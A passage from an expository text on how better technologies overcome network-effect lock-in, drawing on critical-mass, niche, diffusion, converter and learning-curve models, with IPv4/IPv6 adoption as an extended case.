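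Better standards have smaller critical masses in Witt's model, but this does not seem to make it easy for them to displace worse ones. A technology with no users that needs a fifth of the market must still reach that share, and in the model it does so only through an organiser or by chance. *Network Externalities, Critical Masses and Converters* adds that compatibility with the existing standard also affects the critical mass, so the more efficient technology does not always have the smaller one.

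### Gradual improvement and sudden switches

The critical mass can also shrink without any breakthrough. In Loch and Huberman (1999), *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, an old and a new technology both improve gradually, and both are worth more when more people use them. Users reassess the two from time to time and choose the one that seems to perform better, but their judgements are uncertain. Either technology can be a stable standard, and the market can stay with one for a long time and then switch suddenly to the other.

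The critical-mass formula helps to explain the sudden switch. Suppose k is 10 and B starts out worse than A by 2 but gains 1 on it every year. B's critical mass is 60 per cent at the start and 50 per cent after two years, when the products are equally good. It falls to 20 per cent after eight years and to zero after twelve. Before then, enough users may happen to overrate B at the same time to push it past the critical mass, and the remaining users then follow. After twelve years, users switch to B even without such a coincidence.

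Loch and Huberman find that the wait before a new technology takes over depends on how fast each technology improves and how strongly the market resists a switch. A new technology that improves faster takes over sooner. It may do so before it performs as well as the old one if resistance is low, or only long after it catches up if resistance is high. If B's share jumped in the ninth year, a historian might look for a breakthrough in the eighth, even though B had improved at the same rate throughout.

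Luck matters far less in a large market. Suppose everyone uses A, and each person independently tries B one time in twenty. The chance that at least a fifth of them try B at once is about 1.6 per cent in a group of 20, but only about one in ten million in a group of 100. B may therefore do better to start in a small group.

### Hyperselection and niches

Bruckner, Ebeling and colleagues (1996), in *Nonlinear stochastic effects of substitution*, work out how a new technology's chances depend on the size of the group in which it competes. In their model, each of a fixed number of plants uses either the old technology, A, or the new one, B, and sometimes copies a plant that uses the other. In the case that resembles a network effect, each technology spreads faster the more plants already use it. B then gains on A only if m times the number of plants using B exceeds the number using A, where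 m again measures how many times as good B is. B's critical mass is therefore 1/(1 + m) of all plants, as it was for the telephone.

Among 200 plants, a newcomer twice as good as the incumbent needs 67 before others follow. If it starts with ten, it has to be about 20 times as good. Bruckner and colleagues call the incumbent's position hyperselection, because ordinary selection can't remove the winner. Without chance events, a newcomer that starts below the threshold fails every time it is introduced.

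Chance blurs the threshold only slightly. A technology twice as good that starts with 67 of the 200 plants wins about half the time. With 75 it wins about 90 per cent of the time, and with 65 about 40 per cent. From far below the threshold it has practically no hope. By their formula, if a single plant adopts B in a market of N plants, B takes over with probability

(m/(m + 1))^(N − 1)

For a technology twice as good in a market of 200, this is less than one in 10³⁴. In a group of five plants it is about 20 per cent, and in a group of ten about 2.6 per cent.

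Bruckner and colleagues therefore suggest that a new technology should first win a niche, a small group of plants that compete only with one another, and then enter the wider market. Suppose the 200 plants include many isolated groups of five, and single plants keep trying a technology twice as good as the old one. Converting a group takes about five attempts on average, so converting fifteen groups, which have 75 plants between them, takes about 75 attempts. If the barriers between the groups and the rest of the market then come down, the new technology wins the whole market about 90 per cent of the time.

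In one of their simulations, a technology three times as good took over a group of 20 plants, starting from a single plant, after several failures. They call this "tunnelling" through the threshold. The run was lucky, since their formula gives that technology one success in about 240 attempts. Even a group of 20 is large for a newcomer that starts with one plant.

Niches can protect poor technologies as well as good ones. Bruckner and colleagues also study a case with no network effect, where a technology doesn't spread faster as more plants use it. Their formula implies that a technology that is 10 per cent better than the incumbent and starts with one of five plants wins about 24 per cent of the time, while one that is 10 per cent worse wins about 16 per cent of the time. Success in a small niche is therefore weak evidence of quality, and they regard the move to a larger market as the real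 test.

### How fast a better technology spreads

People who respond mainly to a few neighbours can create such niches without any barrier around them. Suppose each person in a large ring deals with the two nearest people on either side, and three adjacent people adopt B, which is slightly better than A. The two at the ends of the trio each have two neighbours out of four who use B, which is enough to keep them using it. The next person along also has two, so that person switches, and B spreads around the ring. On a random network, an adopter's neighbours rarely know one another. If three people in a chain adopt B, the two at the ends each have only one neighbour out of four who uses it, so they stay only if B is more than three times as good as A.

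Islands of a better technology can grow. In Leydesdorff's grid simulations, islands of the losing technology wore away, but neither technology was better overall.

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, asked whether the shape of the network stops mattering when the improvement is large enough. People in their model reconsider from time to time and usually choose whichever option is better for them given what their neighbours use. They sometimes choose the other one, but less often when they would lose more by it. These departures could be mistakes, experiments or unmodelled differences in their circumstances. The error rate is the chance that a person chooses the newcomer, B, when none of their neighbours use it. Kreindler and Young call the spread fast if the average time until half the people use B stays below a fixed limit, however large the population.

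If the error rate is at least 5 per cent, B spreads fast on any network once it is more than 83 per cent better than A. If B is 150 per cent better, the spread takes fewer than 80 reconsiderations per person on average, and if B is 200 per cent better, at most 55. For example, suppose a communication technology is twice as good as the old one, and its potential users reconsider once a week and initially choose the better option nine times in ten. The model predicts wide adoption in less than seven months on any network. These times are upper limits, and the spread can be faster on ring-like networks.

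Suppose that everyone responds to B's share of the whole population and that the error rate is 5 per cent. If B is 50 per cent better, Kreindler and Young's equation implies that its share rises to about 10 per cent and stops there, because as many people give it up as take it up. It grows further only if chance pushes it past about 25 per cent, which is very unlikely in a large population. If B is 83 per cent better, it is just good enough to avoid getting stuck. At a share of 14 per cent, about 14.5 per cent of those who reconsider choose B, so its share keeps rising slowly. Without errors, a technology 83 per cent better would need 35 per cent of the users before anyone else followed.

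The people in this model meet their neighbours repeatedly, but buyers may instead look at a few others chosen at random. Kreindler and Young studied that case in 2013, and *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) restates their result. If each person looks at n others, and n is at least three, B spreads fast whenever its advantage over A is more than n − 2 times A's value. With three others, that means B is more than twice as good as A, so a single user of B in the sample outweighs two users of A. Early on, samples that happen to have a higher share of adopters than the population raise the chance of adoption by more than samples with a lower share reduce it. This effect is weaker in larger samples.

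Arieli and colleagues extend the limits to networks of any shape, including those whose links keep changing, and to several innovations competing at once. They use the payoffs in the critical-mass formula, in which quality and network size add together. Their guarantee doesn't apply if the performance gap is small compared with the network effect, or if people's choices vary too little. In either case, B can remain at a low share for a very long time.

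Their condition implies that the first breakthrough fails against a complete lock-in partly because the simulated buyers never depart from their calculated payoffs. Suppose that k is 10, as in the market where only 1,000 purchases count, and that one buyer in twenty would choose an equally good B while everyone else uses A. With the same type of error as in Kreindler and Young's model, B then needs a gap of only about 1.2 to spread quickly. Even the R buyers' gap of 1.92 after the first breakthrough exceeds that. If only one buyer in a hundred would make that choice, the required gap is about 3.3. The errors needed for the first breakthrough to succeed are large, though, because one buyer in twenty would have to give up 10 units of payoff in a market where the buyers' original preferences were worth only 0.6.

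Errors also explain why some models with local networks give less hopeful results. Heinrich (2015), in *A Discontinuity Model of Technological Change*, simulates people who decide whether to join a new network that has a running cost. A person never joins if none of their neighbours belong. Some neighbourhoods can therefore keep the new technology while others never take it up, particularly on networks with tight local clusters and short paths between distant people. In the equation for the whole market, no network can start from nothing unless its running cost is zero, but an established network survives a rising cost until the number of users has fallen to two thirds of the maximum, and then it collapses.

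### When new rivals keep arriving

All of these models include only rivals present at the outset. In Marengo and Zeppini's *The arrival of the new* (2016), new rivals keep appearing. The paper starts from the Pólya urn, a standard model of self-reinforcing choice. Someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. In a version introduced by the mathematician Fred Hoppe, the urn also contains a black ball, and drawing it adds a ball of a new colour. Marengo and Zeppini extend this by making the chance of a new colour depend on how well earlier new colours have done.

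A market of this kind is never completely closed, which is why Cantner and Vannuccini count it among the ways out of lock-in. But late arrivals rarely do well in Hoppe's version. If the urn starts with only the black ball, about seven colours appear in the first 1,000 draws, and only about seven more in the rest of the first million. A colour that appears after 1,000 draws will hold, on average, about a thousandth of the market in the long run. Hoppe's colours don't differ in quality, so a newcomer can grow only by luck.

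When a newcomer needs a critical mass of users before others follow, having more newcomers makes it more likely that one will reach it. If each newcomer independently had a 1 per cent chance, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the first hundred would succeed.

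## Changing the network effects instead of the product

A buyer in Arthur's model chooses B when the performance gap, G, exceeds c·d, the value of A's lead. A breakthrough raises G. B also gains if c falls, because each extra user of A then matters less to the next buyer. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar tested changes to the network effects in the same simulated market. They made the changes at the same point as the performance breakthrough, after more than 2,000 sales, when A held two thirds of them. In the first run, a thousandfold change in the network effects made no difference. In the second, they halved one of the network effects and B took over the market. The results differ because the network-effect coefficients belong to the buyers in the first run and to the technologies in the second.

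### Whose network effect changes

In the first run they cut r, the value R buyers place on each fellow user of a technology, from 0.01 to 0.00001, and raised s, the same value for S buyers, from 0.01 to 10. They took the unchanged lock-ins as a sign that the system is robust, but both changes push buyers towards A. With r close to zero, R buyers follow their own taste, which is for A. With s at 10, S buyers value A's lead of 667 users at 6,670, while their taste for B is worth only 0.6.

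Reducing s instead would have had a large effect. S buyers return to B as soon as s·d falls below 0.6, so at a lead of 667, cutting s to a twelfth of its value is enough. In another run, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar set s to zero. S buyers then ignored A's lead, R buyers stayed with A, and the market moved back towards equal shares. By the model's arithmetic, A's share falls from 67 per cent to about 52 per cent by the time total sales reach 20,000. No lead can win the S buyers back for A, but R buyers would switch to B if it got more than 60 ahead. That is bound to happen eventually, but half of such markets would still be shared after a million buyers.

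The S buyers in this simulation return to B because they have stopped caring how many people use A. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff instead treat s as the network effect of the losing technology. They suggest that a firm that has lost the race may have to destroy its own network effects, as Sega did when it made a new console that could not play its old games. The run does not support this advice, because if only B's users stopped adding value, an S buyer would get 13.54 from A and 0.8 from B, and would stay with A.

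Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then attached the coefficients to the technologies, so that each user of A adds r to A's value for everyone and each user of B adds s to B's. When they halved r, the lock-ins to A turned into lock-ins to B. With two thirds of the market, A has twice as many users as B, so halving the value each A user adds makes the two networks equally valuable. Buyers then choose by personal taste, but each sale of B now adds twice as much to B's value as a sale of A adds to A's. After about 240 more sales, R buyers stop buying A.

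The size of the cut needed therefore depends on A's market share when the cut is made. If A had 90 per cent of the market, it would have nine times as many users as B, and the cut would have to be ninefold. Even in this simulation, roughly the earliest fifth of lock-ins should survive a halving. If A locks in at buyer 1,000, for example, it already has about 76 per cent of the market when the total passes 2,000 buyers, and its halved network is still worth 7.65, against 4.70 for B's.

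Raising s has the same effect as cutting r, and Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar suggest it might happen gradually as one generation of users replaces another.

### When buyers overlook small differences

Real buyers seldom know exactly how many people use each product. In another set of runs, buyers noticed A's lead only when it exceeded 5 per cent of the market, and otherwise followed their own taste. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten.

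Until buyer 1,200, when 60 is 5 per cent of the total, the race works as it did in Arthur's model, and a technology that gets more than 60 ahead locks in. After that, the lead needed for lock-in keeps growing. It has to exceed 180 at buyer 3,600 and 500 at buyer 10,000, while a random walk has typically wandered only about 60 and 100 from zero by those points. Lock-in after the first 1,200 or so buyers is therefore rare. By the standard random-walk formulas, about one run in five still locks in, so one in ten is well within chance.

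Buyers may also be reluctant to give up the technology they prefer. In a similar simulation they gave it up only for a gain of at least 5 per cent, and again most lock-ins disappeared. If this rule means that the other technology must be worth 5 per cent more to them, the lead needed for lock-in starts at about 62 buyers and grows by one for every 41 sales. About one run in ten would ever reach it.

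Dolfsma and Leydesdorff conclude that lock-in is easier to prevent in large markets, and that a government could help by buying the weaker technology early or by hiding market shares. The first claim depends on the percentage rule, since in Arthur's model a lead of 60 locks in a market of any size. Hiding small differences also doesn't reopen a market that has already locked in, because A's lead soon becomes too large to overlook.

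The 5 per cent rule can, however, turn a reversal into a return to sharing. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar combined it with the halved network effect, applying the rule only once the market had reached 10,000 buyers, and some markets of 30,000 buyers settled near equal shares. As B overtakes A, their shares are for a time so close that, under the rule, buyers go back to their own tastes. B gets through this period before the rule applies unless A locked in after about buyer 4,800, as happens in about a quarter of lock-ins.

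### Does break-out need a third influence?

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff also support their case for a third influence, such as policy, with a pair of equations for two coupled processes:

dx₁/dt = −a·x₁ + D(x₁ − x₂) + S

dx₂/dt = −a·x₂ + D(x₂ − x₁) + S

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of some quantity on the two sides, S is the rate at which each side produces it (not a type of buyer), a is the rate at which it decays, and D is the strength of the coupling. Both sides can rest at S/a. To see whether they stay there, subtract the second equation from the first:

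d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (2D − a)(x₁ − x₂)

A difference between the sides dies away if D is below a/2 and grows if D is above it. With a at 1 and D at 0.6, a small difference grows tenfold in about 11.5 units of time. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff use this instability to explain both lock-in and break-out. They think the spread of a locked-in technology increases D until the lock-in breaks down, and they describe the replacement of video cassettes by DVDs this way.

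The result depends on the sign of the coupling term. In ordinary diffusion, a substance flows from the fuller side to the emptier one, so the first equation would contain D(x₂ − x₁), and any difference would shrink at the rate a + 2D for any D. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's term instead adds to whichever side is ahead and takes from the other. They therefore assume the instability, and the threshold a/2 is only the value of D above which it outweighs decay. The equations also place no bounds on x₁ and x₂, so the smaller one eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a number of users.

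These equations are hard to connect to a market because nobody has derived them from buyers' choices. We therefore cannot tell what to measure to find D, or whether spreading would raise it. In Arthur's model, each sale of A strengthens the lock-in. The equations also have no term for a third influence, which enters only as a possible source of the first small difference.

Their practical proposals are easier to judge because they change terms in the buyer's inequality. A government that buys Linux for its own offices, as a counterweight to Windows, reduces A's lead. A competition authority that makes Microsoft publish its source code, so that rival products can work with Windows, reduces the value of that lead to a buyer. This second proposal creates a converter, a device or rule that gives users of one technology some access to the network of the other.

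### How a converter changes the critical mass

Let cB be the share of A's network that a converter opens to B's users, and cA the share of B's network that it opens to A's users. Both run from 0, for no access, to 1, for complete access. With x again the share of people who use B and k the value of a network that includes everybody, a B user gets G + k[x + cB(1 − x)] and an A user gets k[(1 − x) + cA·x]. Setting the two equal gives B's critical mass:

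x* = (1 − cB − G/k)/(2 − cA − cB)

Without converters this is the earlier formula. With k at 10 and B better by 2, it gives:

| Access of B's users to A's network (cB) | Access of A's users to B's network (cA) | B's critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | zero |

A converter that works only for A's users hurts B, because A's users can then reach people who have switched to B without switching themselves. A converter that works equally well in both directions helps B if B is the better product, because it makes the networks more alike without changing the difference in quality. If the products are equally good, such a converter leaves the critical mass at one half, however well it works.

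The critical mass is zero once cB, the share of the old network that a converter opens to the new technology's users, reaches 1 − G/k. For example, an improvement of G = 2 would fail by itself against a network worth k = 10, but it succeeds from the first user if a converter opens 80 per cent of that network.

The formula also shows that compatibility can outweigh quality, which was Luciano Andreozzi's objection to Witt in *Network Externalities, Critical Masses and Converters* and in *A note on critical masses, network externalities and converters* (2004). If k is 10, an incompatible challenger that is better than A by 4 needs 30 per cent of the market. A challenger that is worse than A by 1 needs only 18 per cent if its users can reach 90 per cent of A's network while A's users can reach none of its network.

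Heinrich (2017), in *Network Externalities and Compatibility Among Standards*, found the same pattern in a simulation where the standards did not differ in quality. A standard that started with 30 per cent of users recovered if its users had enough one-way access to the rival's network, and lost otherwise. Compatibility with a product in a neighbouring market, such as between a web browser and an operating system, can help too. In another simulation, a new standard with 1 per cent of its market quickly took over that market, provided that it worked especially well with a widely used standard in the neighbouring one.

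### When better converters backfire

A converter that helps B need not help everyone. Sen, Jin and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters*, studied users who pay a recurring price, can switch freely, and may decide to use neither technology. In the notation used here, their payoffs are:

Payoff from A = θ·qA + xA + cA·β·xB − pA

Payoff from B = θ·qB + β·xB + cB·xA − pB

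Each user's θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that person puts on quality. The q's are the qualities of the two technologies, the p's are their prices, and xA and xB are their shares of the population. B is the better technology. One B user is worth β times as much to other B users as one A user is to other A users.

If everybody uses A, B gains its first users when cB exceeds 1 + (pB − pA) − (qB − qA). This is the condition for a critical mass of zero, applied to the people who care most about quality. In one of Sen and colleagues' examples, the prices are 0.9 and 2.7, the qualities 1.9 and 4.3, and β is 1.2, and A's users get no access to B's network. B returns once cB exceeds 0.4. Their formulas give these long-run shares:

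| Access of B's users to A's network (cB) | Use A | Use B | Use neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or less | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| 1.00 | 6% | 50% | 44% |

People who put no weight on quality use A only to reach others. They pay 0.9 for a network that is worth 1 when everyone belongs to it, so they leave when its share drops below 90 per cent. Their departure makes A less valuable to people who care slightly more about quality, some of whom also leave. B's users lose little because the converter still connects them to whoever remains. B has reversed the lock-in, but nearly half the population ends up with neither technology.

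The incumbent can also defend itself with a converter. In another example, B would eliminate A without converters, but with perfect converters in both directions A keeps about 82 per cent of users, because A is cheaper and its users can now benefit from B's network without paying for B. Sen and colleagues cite a 1996 model by the economist J. P. Choi in which converters block a transition because A's users no longer fear being stranded if others leave.

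But improving the converter too much can reduce A's share when B's users are so valuable that an A user gains more from one of them, through the converter, than from another A user. Everyone who moves from B to A then makes A less attractive to its existing users. In one such example, improving cA from 0.85 to 1 lowers A's share from 64 to 61 per cent and B's from 28 to 22 per cent.

Under the same condition, cA·β greater than 1, the market may never settle. B first attracts people who care about quality. As B's network grows, A becomes more attractive because it is a cheaper way to reach that network, and some of B's users move to A. As B shrinks, A's users can reach fewer people through the converter, so A loses users too, until B becomes attractive again and the cycle restarts. Sen and colleagues prove that these cycles never occur without converters. Their main model assumes free switching,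 and they note that very high switching costs would make cycles less likely.

### IPv4 and IPv6

Every device on the internet needs an address, and the older addressing standard, IPv4, allows only a few billion. IPv6 allows vastly more, but a device that has only one kind of address cannot communicate directly with a device that has only the other. Sen and colleagues used the two standards as an example in 2009, with IPv4 as the incumbent. They assumed that the two were about equally good and that a user of one was worth as much as a user of the other, which makes β equal to 1 and endless switching impossible. IPv6's main advantage would be price, as providers ran out of IPv4 addresses and charged more for them.

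Under the critical-mass formula, if a converter let IPv6 users reach 95 per cent of the IPv4 internet, the price saving would have to be worth at least 5 per cent of the whole network before anyone gained by relying on IPv6 alone. With no saving, the converter would have to be perfect.

Network operators reduced the saving from switching to IPv6 by stretching the supply of IPv4 addresses. They put many devices behind one shared address, a practice called network address translation, and bought unused addresses from one another. *Economic Factors Affecting IPv6 Deployment* (2019), published by ARIN, the North American address registry, argues that these methods extended IPv4's life and that the change is a competition between standards rather than a migration. In the full study, *The hidden standards war*, Kuerbis and Mueller (2020) expected address sharing and conversion technologies to support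 a mix of IPv4 and IPv6 for the foreseeable future.

So far they have been right. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 per cent. It had reached 49.56 per cent nine months earlier. The average across several trackers was 43 per cent, and countries differed widely, with France at 73 per cent and Egypt at 4. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, puts the world figure at 42 per cent and attributes the difference mostly to APNIC's weighting each economy by its number of internet users.

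The share of users with IPv6 overstates how far it has replaced IPv4, because most devices that have IPv6 also use IPv4. In Sen and colleagues' model, users can adopt either technology or neither, but not both. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) reports that IPv6 carried only about 8 per cent of traffic at AMS-IX, a large internet exchange in Amsterdam, although that figure leaves out what big content companies deliver from caches inside their customers' networks.

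A market with strong network effects should tip once the newcomer passes its critical mass, but IPv6 has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2018. A plausible explanation is that converters and devices that use both standards let users of each reach nearly everyone, so the networks are worth about the same and each operator decides based on its own costs. APNIC describes this pattern, in which older operators want a return on the money they put into IPv4, while newer ones such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio have found it cheaper to build on IPv6. IPv6 adoption in India is at 72 per cent.

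Policy has helped in some countries. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* credits two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training for the milestone, reached on 28 October 2026. In China, where the state sets targets, 869 million people, or 77 per cent of internet users, were using IPv6 by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026). Yet IPv6 carried only 34.55 per cent of the country's traffic in June 2026, and a new plan runs to 2030. These cases fit Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's third influence, but policy is not the only route, since India's operators had commercial reasons to switch.

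Many websites have gained IPv6 support without their owners deciding to add it. In August 2026, 54 per cent of 5.3 million website hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6, up from 41 per cent in January 2022, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*. Much of the increase came from hosting and delivery companies such as Cloudflare, which can provide IPv6 to all their customers at once. These companies act as Witt's diffusion agents, and they don't need to persuade anyone to give up IPv4.

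Sites that don't support IPv6 still tie users to IPv4. When Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (2026) tested the top million web hosts, only 31.7 per cent worked over IPv6 from all five test locations. Without a converter, a device with only IPv6 could not reliably reach the other two thirds. The usual converter combines DNS64, which gives an IPv4-only site a made-up IPv6 address containing its IPv4 address, with NAT64, which translates the traffic between the two protocols.

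In November 2026 Google began a preview of computing clusters whose machines use this method and have no private IPv4 addresses (Mitchell, 2026, *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine*). Operators of large AI clusters can run out of private IPv4 addresses before computing capacity or electricity. IPv6 has a performance advantage for them, and the converter lets them adopt it without losing access to services that still run only on IPv4.

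## When the incumbent keeps improving too

A breakthrough in B helps it less if A is also improving. In the simulations of Arthur's market, A's product stays the same after the breakthrough and only its lead grows. Real manufacturers keep cutting costs and refining designs, so B may have limited time to turn a technical advantage into sales.

### Learning curves

In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output to date doubles. T. P. Wright described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, and economists call it a learning curve. If the first unit costs C₁, a unit made after x others costs about

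C₁ · x^(−b)

The fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). It has averaged about 21 per cent for lithium-ion battery cells, according to *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (Yao, Benson and Chueh, 2024). A rate of 20 per cent means b is about 0.32.

Suppose that A and B follow the same 20 per cent learning curve, and that manufacturers have made 100,000 units of A and 1,000 of B. B then costs about 4.4 times as much to make as A (100^0.32). A's cost advantage depends on the ratio of the two outputs, whereas its advantage in Arthur's model depends on the difference between them. If A's output grew tenfold while B's stood still, A's cost advantage would roughly double, to 9.2, but the difference in output would grow about tenfold.

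The ratio also means that B's early doublings come quickly. B needs 1,000 more units for its next 20 per cent saving, and A needs 100,000. The figures below, calculated from the formula, show how the gap closes.

| Units of B made so far | B's cost as a multiple of A's, if A's output stops | The same, if A sells nine units for each one of B | B's total losses if A's output stops |
|---|---|---|---|
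| 1,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2,900 |
| 8,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 13,100 |
| 32,000 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 30,600 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 42,000 |

B makes these losses, given here in multiples of A's unit cost, because it has to sell at that cost to find buyers. Nearly a third of them come from the first 7,000 sales. Investors can bear the losses, or a government can, as in Arthur's subsidies. So can buyers who have a use for which A is unsuitable. Steamships found such buyers by working as tugs, towing large sailing ships in and out of port, and early railways did so by carrying goods to and from canals before competing with them.

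If A continues to sell, B may never catch up through learning alone. If B gets a tenth of new sales, its cost settles at about twice A's. B needs half of new sales to close the gap completely. A breakthrough can make a large difference even if B still costs more than A at first. If a new design halves B's cost and A's output stops, B matches A's cost after about 11,600 units instead of 100,000, and the losses fall from 42,000 to about 3,300.

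A modest advantage can also disappear. Suppose a breakthrough makes B 10 per cent cheaper than A, but network effects keep buyers with A. A matches B's cost once its total output has grown by another 39 per cent.

### A simulation in which both sides innovate

Windrum and Birchenhall (2004), in *Structural change in the presence of network externalities*, simulate technological successions in a market where the makers of both technologies keep improving their products. A succession opens up new uses and attracts new kinds of buyer, as the car did by eventually creating suburban commuters and travelling sales staff who depended on it. They distinguish this from a substitution, such as compact discs replacing vinyl records, in which people use the new technology much as they used the old one.

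New buyers were already central to two earlier models that Windrum and Birchenhall describe. In Oz Shy's 1996 model, successive generations of buyers can have different preferences. The new technology has one feature that the old one lacks, and the two are otherwise identical and cost the same. Shy found that the new technology replaces the old one only if firms make it, a new group of buyers values the extra feature, and it is competitive on the features that both share. Buyers must also accept quality as a substitute for network size, as they do in the critical-mass formula.

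Franco Malerba and co-authors built a 1999 model of the computer industry in which each group of buyers ignores a product until it meets the group's minimum standards of quality and price. Above those minimums, a product appeals more as its performance improves and its price falls, and also as its market share and advertising grow, which can lock buyers in. New firms enter with the new technology and go bankrupt unless they satisfy some group before their money runs out, so a group that the old technology serves badly can keep them in business. But the model assumes every new design is better and cheaper than every old one. The new technology is therefore certain to replace the old once firms and buyers explore the new designs, and the model cannot show an incumbent holding off a better rival.

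Windrum and Birchenhall removed that guarantee. Their market has 60 consumers in eight groups, and a consumer's benefit from a product has three parts:

benefit = direct utility + indirect utility + γ × market share

Direct utility comes from the product's features, and indirect utility comes from the money left after paying for it. The last term is the network effect, whose strength is γ.

Each firm designs its product for one group of consumers. Each period, it tests a design that combines features copied from successful rivals with random changes, and adopts it only if its target group would prefer it. Firms set prices by adding a fixed percentage to average cost, so they can't cut their margins to keep a rival out. Groups of consumers that do better than average grow, and the others shrink. If nothing disturbs this market, it nearly always ends with one group and one design, and usually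 with one firm.

The first stage lasts between 100 and 200 periods and involves only the old technology. In the shock that follows, new firms replace the weakest old ones, and new groups of consumers replace the smallest old groups. The new products have features that the new consumers value and the old products lacked. Old and new firms both continue to innovate in the second stage, which lasts between 100 and 600 periods.

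### What decided the outcome

Windrum and Birchenhall ran the simulation 1,000 times with randomly chosen settings, and the new technology took over in 456 runs. They deliberately chose a range of settings in which successions were not rare, so this result does not mean that successions happen nearly half the time.

They then estimated the probability of a succession, P, from conditions at or before the shock and the lengths of the two stages. They started with 22 candidate variables and used a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary ones. It kept four:

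ln[P/(1 − P)] = −0.31 + 1.76·Q − 0.65·N + 0.40·T − 0.33·F

Q is the quality gap, meaning the direct utility of the best-served new group minus that of the best-served old group just after the shock. N is γ, the strength of the network effect, T is the length of the second stage relative to the first, and F is the fixed cost that every firm pays each period. Each variable is measured in standard deviations from its average. The equation gives these probabilities:

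| Conditions | Probability of a succession |
|---|---|
| All four at their averages | 42% |
| Quality gap one standard deviation higher | 81% |
| Network effect one standard deviation stronger | 28% |
| Second stage relatively longer by one standard deviation | 52% |
| Fixed cost one standard deviation higher | 35% |

The equation was estimated on 900 runs and tested on the other 100. In the test, it missed 16 per cent of the successions and predicted a succession in 17 per cent of the runs that had none.

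The quality gap matters most. By these estimates, raising it by about 0.37 of a standard deviation offsets a network effect one standard deviation stronger. The equation uses the gap at entry, so a technology with great potential but poor first products has worse odds. The new products won 306 of 409 runs (75 per cent) when they started out better, and 150 of 591 (25 per cent) when they started out worse.

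Price matters mainly through fixed costs. The difference in indirect utility between old and new buyers was dropped during variable selection. Suppose the fixed cost is 3 per period, the top of the published range. A firm that supplies all 60 consumers spends 0.05 per unit on it, while a newcomer that makes five units spends 0.60. The newcomer's price has to include that difference, and a better design may not make up for it.

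A long first stage gives the old firms more periods to refine their designs, while newcomers have more time to recover from a poor start if the second stage is long. In Arthur's model, by contrast, delay helps the incumbent only by letting it gain more users.

Newcomers that started with an advantage lost 103 of their 409 runs. Windrum and Birchenhall attribute this to old firms improving their products faster after the shock, which they call a sailing ship effect. The runs are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because strong network effects, high fixed costs and a short second stage also lower good newcomers' chances in the same equation, and none of its variables measures how fast either side improved after the shock. The old firms also always follow the same rules for innovation. The simulation therefore supports the idea that an incumbent can survive by continuing to improve,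 but it doesn't show whether a challenger makes the old firms try harder.

### Are sailing ship effects real?

The term goes back to S. C. Gilfillan, who wrote in 1935 that sailing ships underwent a spurt of technical improvement after steamships were introduced in the 1860s. The term implies that the threat caused the improvement. The order of events alone can't show that, since shipbuilders might have made the same improvements anyway.

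Windrum and Birchenhall also cite a 1994 study by Payson of consumer products in Sears catalogues between 1928 and 1993. Even low-technology goods such as sofas and shoes became better. Average improvement was 2 to 3 per cent a year, and 7 to 9 per cent for higher-technology products, while average prices fell. This is good evidence that established products keep improving, but not of a sailing ship effect, which would require improvement to speed up when a rival appeared, and by more than in similar products without a rival.

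Ordinary improvement in A can erase B's lead. If B becomes 30 per cent better than A and then stops improving, A catches up in about nine years by improving 3 per cent a year, or in about three and a half years at 8 per cent. If rivals do provoke extra effort from A's makers, forecasts based on A's past rate of improvement will underestimate what B has to beat.

### When the leader slows down

B can also overtake without a breakthrough if A's improvement slows as its market share grows. Cantner and Vannuccini show this with the replicator model, which economists adapted from the theory of natural selection. A technology's market share, s, changes at the rate

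v · s · (f − F)

where f is the technology's merit, such as its low cost, F is the average merit of all the technologies weighted by market share, and v is the speed at which buyers respond. If merits are fixed, the best technology ends up with the whole market. Windrum and Birchenhall use a similar rule to make groups of consumers grow or shrink.

Cantner and Vannuccini then let the technologies improve, following a 1998 model by Mariana Mazzucato. If technologies with larger market shares improve faster, the leader's advantage reinforces itself. They also try the opposite rule, in which a technology improves in proportion to the share of the market it does not hold. The leader's improvement then slows as it approaches monopoly, and the smaller rival catches up and may overtake it. In their simulation with two technologies, both are still in use when the market settles.

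Suppose each technology's cost falls by 10 per cent a year multiplied by the share of the market it lacks. A has 90 per cent of the market and costs 20 per cent less than B. A's cost then falls by about 1 per cent a year and B's by about 9 per cent, so B matches A's cost in less than three years.

Learning curves partly support this rule when B is young. If A's makers have produced 100,000 units and sell 9,000 a year, a 20 per cent learning curve lowers their cost by about 2.7 per cent over the next year. If B's makers have produced 1,000 units and sell another 1,000, their cost falls by 20 per cent, although they have only a tenth of sales. B's cost falls more slowly as its output accumulates, and if its share stays at a tenth, it never catches up this way.

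The replicator model has no network effects, since a technology's merit does not depend on how many people use it. The model applies best where the incumbent's advantage comes from production.

### Sodium-ion and lithium-ion batteries

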